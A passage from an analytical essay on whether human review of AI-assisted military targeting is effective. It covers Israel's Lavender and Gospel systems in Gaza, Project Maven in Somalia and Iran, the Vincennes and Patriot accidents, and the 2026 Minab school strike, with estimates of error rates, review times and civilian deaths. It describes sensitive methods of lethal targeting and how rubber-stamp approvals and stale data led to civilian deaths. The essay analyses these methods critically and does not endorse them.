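The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds comes from one of the officers Abraham interviewed, describing a personal routine. The officer normally spent about that long on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

Other officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval for using Lavender's lists, which had previously been only an aid. By their account, they were then to treat its output much like an order, and nobody had to check the reasons for a score or look at the raw intelligence.

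The IDF denied this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

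The accounts conflict most directly over what Lavender is. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Sariel's unit described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The officer said the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. The description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement, although the officer also stressed that people make the final decisions.

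The two accounts of human review could both be true, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly consistent, and asks whether anyone analyses and vets a target after the system's initial analysis.

Dwoskin later reported a wider range of times for vetting recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, from three minutes to five hours. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory", and many of them had to do this vetting. The IDF had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. One person said halving the work was acceptable in a war, but "then they sometimes cut all the work." Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at certain times the only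 requirement was that the target was male.

The three-minute and 20-second figures may refer to different units, weeks or steps in the process. Neither investigation gives an average, so it is unknown whether the officer with the 20-second routine was typical. But both describe a check that the target was male, and strikes without independent corroboration.

By a rough calculation, the army appears to have had more time for each review than the officer used. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, according to Abraham's sources. Reviewing all of them would take 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. 100 analysts could finish the longer review in about 15 shifts of 12 hours. The real task was harder, because the list kept changing and the analysts also had to vet Gospel's recommendations. But most of the people on the list were suspected junior members, and the army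 could have waited two weeks before bombing their homes.

One officer defended the short reviews and called them a deliberate choice. For a junior militant, the officer told Abraham, "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The shortage of time was therefore at least partly induced, in Amoroso and colleagues' sense of the term.

This also makes the quick approvals in Gaza weaker evidence of automation bias, because the officers may just have been following orders. The approvals are therefore compatible with the Israeli experiment in which military personnel were reluctant to approve software's proposals. Training such officers to be more sceptical would do little good unless their orders also changed.

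### Lavender's error rate and the army's thresholds

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Intelligence staff got this figure by taking several hundred names at random and judging whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. If they checked 300 names, the margin of sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way. But the result also depended on what the checkers counted as affiliation and on the score at which a name made the list.

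Several decisions by people affected who died, and the software's error rate captures only part of their effect.

| Decision | What the sources reported | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an operative | The training data included some civil defence workers | Which people score highly |
| The score that makes someone a target | Lower on days without enough targets | The length of the list and the share of it that is wrong |
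| Corroboration | One human source instead of two, and sometimes none | How many mistakes people catch |
| Civilian deaths allowed per strike | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior operative | How many other people may die |

As in the ammunition depot example, lowering the threshold makes a larger share of the list wrong, even with the same software. A senior officer told Abraham that the army lowered Lavender's threshold under pressure for more targets: "They really shouted at us." At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program began to mark police officers and civil defence personnel. The estimate of 3,700 mistakes, 10 percent of 37,000, is therefore unreliable, because the army may have measured the error rate at a different threshold from the one that produced the list.

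The check for a male target could catch only a small part of these errors. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes confused militants with their relatives, with people of the same name and nickname, or with someone who now had a militant's old phone. Confirming that the target is a man exposes the error if a woman is using the phone, but not if the militant's brother now has it.

Even if Lavender had identified every operative correctly, it would not have protected the families. If the army allows 15 civilian deaths for each junior operative, strikes on 100 of them could kill up to 1,500 civilians within the rules. Two sources said that before the war the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. The IDF says that it does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive, and rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands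 of people in their homes.

Software also helped estimate civilian harm. A soldier told Dwoskin about a planned bombing of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided the count by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the program showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb.

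If a district normally has 1,000 residents and the tower detects 200 phones, the program calculates 20 percent and shows green. But if every phone belongs to an adult who is with one child, 400 people are there and the true figure is 40 percent. A district average also can't show that one building is crowded in an otherwise empty street. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations. The soldier thought phoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

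### Fewer linguists and more engineers

Unit 8200, which Sariel led, is a rare example of an intelligence organisation that changed its staffing to suit AI. Sariel argued in his book that technology could replace 80 percent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders thought to resist AI and closed some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 percent of its employees worked in engineering and technology jobs.

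The software could not fully replace the linguists. Dwoskin reports that an internal audit found some of the Arabic-language programs failed to interpret important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. An analyst who knows the speakers might be able to, but not across thousands of calls a day, which is why the unit wanted software.

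An analyst could click through to the evidence behind a prediction, but the reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. A former senior official doubted that even the person preparing a report always knew the difference. Commanders in that position cannot calibrate their trust in the software, because they do not know when they are relying on it.

Low-level analysts could once bypass their bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders said that the emphasis on technology weakened this practice and was a significant reason why Hamas surprised Israel. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. These former leaders may be settling scores after a disaster, and commanders have also ignored good warnings when no AI was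 involved. But their account is consistent with the concern that cutting staff also removes people who would challenge an AI system's conclusions.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers have something closer to a before-and-after comparison for Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines American strikes around December 2017 and was written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's computer vision that month at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The Intercept published its version of the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

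Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an Intercept article, gives the counts. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
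| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If the earlier rate of deaths per strike had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

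The change in the rate is less certain. The rate rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine strikes) to slightly more than one in five of the later ones (about 32). If the risk in each strike had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Airwars counts the minimum number of deaths it can document, so better local reporting could also raise the count without any change in the strikes.

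The comparison cannot separate Maven's effect from changes in strike policy. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk in each one.

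Maven may still have contributed. Its aims included finding more targets and speeding up targeting, and the number of strikes more than doubled. If Maven caused harm by making more strikes possible, deaths per strike would be the wrong measure, because it could stay flat while total deaths rose. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, or find a similar country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was not introduced. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

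The data provide no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They also do not show that Maven increased civilian deaths, although a reader could easily infer that from the Intercept's headline.

Newer data may be harder to interpret because US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. The rate of 104 strikes in 11 months is higher than the 153 in two years that Airwars counted after Maven's arrival, but outside monitors can no longer compare their own estimates with official ones.

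### Iran: 13,000 targets in 38 days

The war in Somalia involved a few strikes a month, whereas the American campaign against Iran in 2026 hit hundreds of targets a day. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. That is an average of about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

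Commanders could ask the Maven Smart System to list targets of a particular kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. It also matched units to targets and drafted courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. Using one instead should reduce the load of switching between screens, but it does not reduce the number of targets that somebody has to judge.

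The officials Klare quotes say little about that judgement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said AI sifts data in seconds so leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He implies that people decide, but does not explain who reviews a target, for how long or with what evidence. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order.

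In February 2024, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The officer said that people double-checked Maven's recommendations and that it did not decide whether to strike. A procedure that works for 85 strikes may not work in a campaign with 150 times as many targets.

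The tempo alone does not show that approval was nominal in Iran. At an average of 342 targets a day, giving each one half an hour of one officer's time takes 171 hours. A large headquarters can find the 15 officers needed to cover that in 12-hour shifts. Some targets may also have gone through a full review before the war. But the workload is above average on the busiest days, and the approving officer depends on the many people who build and check the target folders.

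It is also hard to say how much of the tempo was due to AI. The Carnegie Endowment judged that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but the 2003 air campaign against Iraq involved more than 41,000 flights in 30 days without such software. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, which works out at over 440 a day. The two armed forces may count targets differently, so this does not prove that Israel worked faster.

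Accuracy figures for Maven's object recognition date from 2024 or earlier, so they are little help in judging the models used over Iran two years later. According to Manson's book, as cited by The Intercept, the first generation of models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because the models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. By May 2024, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed that its models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

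Concern about human review grew during the year, especially after a missile struck a school in Minab. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Secrecy, selective leaks and missing baselines

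The role of AI in a strike can stay secret for a long time, as happened after a 2019 strike in Syria. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

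Detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is in it, and the men's lives depended on that judgement. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, from Manson's book, so for seven years anyone studying AI and civilian harm would have counted this as a strike that did not involve AI.

Secrecy also affects which wars researchers study. Nadibaidze and colleagues chose their cases partly because information about them was accessible. They could not verify the accounts independently, so they treat them as signs of trends. Gaza dominates the debate about nominal approval partly because Israeli officers talked to journalists. An army with equally hasty reviews would attract much less attention if its officers did not talk to the press.

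The insiders who speak publicly are a self-selected group. It is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without government approval, so those who take the risk are likely to feel strongly about what they saw. Officials have an incentive to praise the systems. Stanley praised Maven at a conference held by Palantir, which makes it, and Kohavi boasted about the number of targets. The public therefore hears the harshest criticism from insiders and claims about speed from officials, but seldom hears how the systems are used on an ordinary shift.

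The two investigations of Lavender agree on some claims, which makes those claims more credible, but perhaps not by much. Their sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

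Even with full access, researchers would need a human baseline to compare with the software's 10 percent error rate. That rate is alarming when each error can destroy a family's home, but it does not show whether people would have done better. One senior officer told Abraham that a statistical mechanism was more trustworthy than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That might be right, but the IDF had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so it may have had no record of how accurately people could identify them. Its careful checks on a few dozen senior commanders would not provide that baseline, because they were a different task.

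The same gap weakens the claims in AI's favour. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but showing this requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. Armed forces can make such comparisons. According to two of Dwoskin's sources, an internal Israeli audit found one language-processing program less accurate than human officers.

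## Three accidents: Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school

Accident investigators can get evidence that war reporters cannot, because they can question everyone involved and compare the answers with recordings of what the screens showed. The US Navy did this after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. British and American officials did it after Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon has also investigated the missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, but by late September it had not published its findings, so public accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials.

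### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude and received the code from its transponder, a radio device that answers identification queries. Aegis could not tell an Airbus from a fighter by the radar echo, so the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. They gave the captain information that did not match the ship's own recordings. The investigation therefore supports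 about half of the common account, which is that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew overruled it.

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | Climbing throughout |
| Speed | About 455 knots and rising | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | A military code linked to F-14 fighters | A code of the kind that airliners use |

The military code may have been a real signal from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification had left his querying device set to the range of the airport, where it could have picked up a military plane on the ground. After his report, crew members who expected an F-14 seem to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment".

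Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard to aim the other at the gunboats. Someone said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this. A crew member checked a list of scheduled flights but missed it, perhaps partly because the flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

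Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This conclusion is the best support for the popular story, but the design made the data awkward to check. The large displays in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it off a small screen more than once to know whether the aircraft was climbing.

Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School raises another possibility. The airliner's track number changed during the incident, and the system reassigned the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

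The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same airliner and judged that it was no threat, though his ship was not in the gun battle. On the Vincennes, nobody successfully compared what people were saying with what the screens showed. Rogers had a large, trained team, but it gave him a worse picture than the software held because most of the team was building on one mistaken report. A bigger staff is therefore not always a safeguard.

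### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews made roughly the opposite mistake by accepting incorrect answers from the software.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

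In its accident summary (2004), the British defence ministry found several faults behind that decision. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little contact with anyone who had a wider view of the airspace. They were also poorly prepared to question what the screen showed, because their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

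On 2 April the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) recounts that an officer had ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it could fire as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer may have thought that the decision to fire was still to come, but the earlier choice of automatic mode had already delegated it to the system.

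A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense if dozens of missiles are arriving at once, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

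With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It then gives about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms are wrong. Patriot actually engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of its targets were friendly. A crew that had practised against heavy missile attacks would have had no sense of how likely an alarm was to be false.

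Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both systems can run with more or less automation. The Army tended to treat automatic operation as normal and the operator as its monitor. The Navy expected commanders and crews to understand the automation well enough to adjust it to the situation, and left more of the judgement to them. The report argues that an organisation can therefore build automation bias into its procedures and training, regardless of the individual operator.

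That is persuasive about Patriot, and it matches the Defense Science Board's findings, but it is weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. Ships at sea and batteries beside a busy air route face different traffic, and ballistic missiles leave a Patriot crew very little time for judgement. The Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, and in December 2024, a month after the report came out, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived.

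### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which appears to have been the intended target. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class when the first missile struck, at about 11:16. A second hit the building less than a minute later. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

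Counts of the dead differ. Airwars identified victims by name from many independent sources and also gives the figures that the county prosecutor announced in April. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes Iranian state media. A group of Democratic senators used reported figures in a July letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published.

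| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, by name | At least 157 | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including a fetus | 120 students |
| Iranian state media, via Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Letter from Senator Schiff's office | At least 175 | About 120 |

The prosecutor said an earlier total of 168 dead had been too high. The state media figure of 168 children may therefore be that earlier total, which already included adults, and state media may then have added the adults again. The Airwars count is the most reliable of the four because other people can check the names.

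### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Xinhua article based on CNN's reporting. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows a crowd apparently playing in the schoolyard.

The American target database did not reflect changes at the site, Bloomberg reported in June. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the version that the Los Angeles Times carried. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so commanders never received the note. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

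That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases, answered Bloomberg only with a general remark about how thorough its analysts are. When the agency passed the entry to Central Command, which ran the war, the entry's "target coding" still labelled the school building as military, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

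The age of the pictures may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's second investigation, from September, which describes a 2018 image that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, even the old imagery should have shown a school. In that case, either nobody looked closely at this building or the people who looked saw what the label had led them to expect.

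Evidence was also available outside the classified systems. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found the school online with little difficulty. An officer could have done the same without a spy or new satellite images, but would have needed a reason to search for this address among all the others.

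### Warnings that covered everything

CNN's sources said that both databases, MIDB and MARS, carried clear warnings that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets included alerts. Three sources told CNN that commanders ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

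By this account, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war. Analysts first updated the entries for the most threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can move. Many lower-ranked entries were still out of date when the war began, some by ten years, and senior commanders approved strikes on those targets anyway.

If the warning applied to Iranian targets in general, it would have looked much the same on the entry for the school as on the entry for a working barracks. Officers soon stop noticing a warning that appears everywhere. The only specific warning was the analyst's 2019 note, which was in the wrong system. Still, a general warning that data may be stale is an instruction to check, and people with authority chose to go ahead without checking.

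Striking the launchers first was reasonable, since they could fire at American forces within hours. Striking the fixed sites before anyone had updated their records is much harder to justify. The United States chose the day the war started, and the naval base would still have been there a week later. The shortage of time was largely "induced", in Amoroso and colleagues' term. An opening attack does gain from surprise, but that is a weaker reason to hurry a strike on a building than on an aircraft, which can be moved.

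*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials as saying that reviewers normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which gives them another chance to catch such mistakes. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab, and a reviewer who saw only the old file would have had little reason to ask.

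It is also unclear whether Central Command ordered the optional vetting step. According to The Decoder, one former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If the vetting took place, it failed, which would be more worrying for other targets than if it had been skipped.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking every target for half an hour, by looking at a recent image and searching the internet, would have taken about 500 hours, or 21 people working 12-hour shifts for two days. The real list was probably longer than the number of targets struck, and some sites would have needed more than half an hour. But an organisation with thousands of intelligence analysts could have done even several times that much work if its leaders had wanted it done.

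### What Maven did and did not do

Early coverage suggested that AI had picked the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, used within the Maven Smart System, generated roughly 1,000 target suggestions on the first day. That number alone doesn't show whether the school was among them.

That now looks unlikely. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the target. Albergotti's sources say the compound was probably on a list the United States had built over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) also refers to "preselected lists of targets".

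Maven more likely contributed by speeding up the handling of targets already on file. Bloomberg reported in September that staff used it to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

Those people seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the data was sound. This resembles an error of omission, except that Maven may never have been meant to check the data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that looks for such problems. If both the company's statement and the staff's expectation were sincere, people relied on a check that nobody was making, and the failure lay in what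 they had learned about the system. Telling them clearly what Maven did not check would have taken almost no effort.

Erfan's headline overstates the investigators' findings. According to the article, they listed overreliance on AI as one of several factors, along with outdated intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

### The people who had left

In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. ProPublica reports that a former special operations targeting specialist named Bryant worked there as a senior adviser. Bryant's supervisor was a veteran strike-team targeter who had also investigated war crimes for the United Nations. Both knew how target lists are put together, and their job was to look for civilians on them.

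Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had most of the programme dismantled. The published staffing figures do not match exactly. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the programme had 200 people at its height, with roughly 30 at the centre. By another count, the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine. Bloomberg reported that programme staff across the whole department were cut by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people.

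The cut that mattered most for Iran was at Central Command, where the team shrank from ten people to one. Newswav reported that a handful of posts were restored during the operations. According to Bloomberg, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The original ten might have found the school. If they had shared 1,000 targets over two days of 12-hour shifts, they would have had about 14 minutes for each, compared with less than a minute and a half for one person. Fourteen minutes is enough time to spot a football pitch painted in a yard. They might also have started months earlier, which Newswav treats as the main loss, and a specialist would probably have begun with buildings near homes.

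There is good reason for doubt, however, because the database entry stayed wrong for the more than two years that the programme ran at something like full strength before the cuts. The school had been separate from the base since about 2016. Perhaps the team had no reason to go through the Iranian list when no war was in prospect, but without the full inquiry nobody can say whether it would have checked this building in time.

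The shortage of people extended beyond civilian protection to targeting itself. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, described targeting as a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. The cuts of 2025 made the existing shortage worse.

### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

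Associated Press (2026) quotes an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a report in April.

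In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, Central Command still had the report. CNN's sources said Central Command had locked down the interviews, including material that could have helped officers still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. Nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence.

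The sources suspected that Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation had replaced the third stage and was taking time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Both explanations could be true, and the second would be a good reason for delay if the Pentagon eventually publishes.

President Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered whether the strike was legal in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, using the evidence then available.

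Because of the secrecy, public accounts do not establish who approved the Minab target, what was on that person's screen or how many minutes the review took, which are the facts that matter most for judging human control. The accounts trace the history of the database entry fairly well but describe the decision to use it only vaguely. Fogarty, by contrast, could reconstruct events aboard the Vincennes almost second by second from the ship's tapes.

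### Bad data, or no chance to catch it?

Albergotti's sources blame the people who compile target lists and argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare satellite images and search the internet far faster than analysts. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also attributes the strike to faulty historical data, and Lawfare calls bad data the likely cause.

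The case for this view is that a correct entry would have kept the school off the list, however rushed the headquarters was. Removing the AI would have changed much less, because the old entry would still have been there and air forces managed very large opening attacks long before Maven.

But a wrong entry does not fully explain the strike, because everyone involved had reason to expect errors. The databases carried warnings about them, and auditors had reported them in 2020. Armed forces check targets before a strike because lists contain mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued within two weeks that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Shanahan, who has every reason to defend military AI, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

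Speed also increases the damage that bad data can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose one in 500 entries on a target list is a civilian building labelled as military. A force that strikes 50 targets a week from that list will hit such a building about once every ten weeks, and after the first one it can stop and look for others. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day will hit about two before anyone has investigated the first. Lawfare similarly warns that AI allows bad results "at unprecedented speed and scale".

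The two explanations mostly cover different parts of the accident. Bad data explains why the label was wrong, and the decision to strike without updating it explains why the error wasn't corrected before the missiles were launched. The evidence for that decision is fairly strong, though it comes from a few anonymous sources. The evidence that staff cuts contributed is weaker. The cuts certainly removed people who might have objected, but the entry had also gone uncorrected for years while those people were in their posts. The evidence that Maven was to blame is the weakest, unless the unpublished report shows that officers skipped a check because they believed the software had done it.

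It is equally doubtful that AI would have prevented the strike. A program that compares images could have flagged the new wall and the football pitch, but it would then have added the school to a queue of alerts for people who were already disregarding warnings.

### What three failures can prove

A single accident is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works. The Vincennes shot down Flight 655 despite having accurate data and a trained crew, so those two safeguards are not sufficient. The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado shows that a right to refuse gives little protection when the crew has one minute to decide and the screen shows a false label.

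Accidents cannot show how often review fails, since the public learns of them only because people died. If officers removed fifty mislabelled schools and clinics from the list of targets in Iran in February, the public has probably never heard of it. The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are the exception, because the Defense Science Board counted the friendly flights as well as the two shootdowns.

The cases also point to different remedies. The captain of the Vincennes would have done better to trust his system's data more, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in Kuwait should have been more doubtful of theirs. A general instruction to be sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crew, but it might have made the captain's mistake more likely.

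Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. An investigator who knows that the building was a school will notice the painted walls at once, but an analyst in February had a long list of other buildings with their own walls and yards. The Pentagon could measure how hard the task was by going back through every target from the first day of the war and counting how many entries were out of date and how many errors the reviewers removed before launch. Its analysts could do this from existing files, and they would learn far more about human review than from another reconstruction of one strike.

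## Keeping human review effective, and testing whether it is

Armed forces can try to improve human review by giving officers better training, clearer displays, more colleagues or fewer cases to review. Each of these uses up some of the time or staff that the software was supposed to save, so it matters which of them help officers catch wrong recommendations.

### Training officers on the software's mistakes

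A course on the limits of AI may help officers reject bad advice but not help them notice what the software missed. Explaining automation bias to students had this effect in Skitka's research.

Practice on the software's actual mistakes would probably teach reviewers more than a lecture. Boardman and McNeish want training environments where people can learn how a system behaves, and where it fails, under the conditions they can expect. A targeting cell could spend a day reviewing 40 old target folders, ten of them wrong, and see the right answer after each one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this kind of practice.

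Training on this scale would take a lot of staff time. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to a Pentagon official. Training each user for one day would take more than 100,000 working days, or over 400 years of one person's work. The Pentagon could start with the much smaller group who check folders or approve targets. But it would have to repeat some of the training after each major software change, or officers would miss new weaknesses while watching for old ones.

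### Showing the age of the evidence

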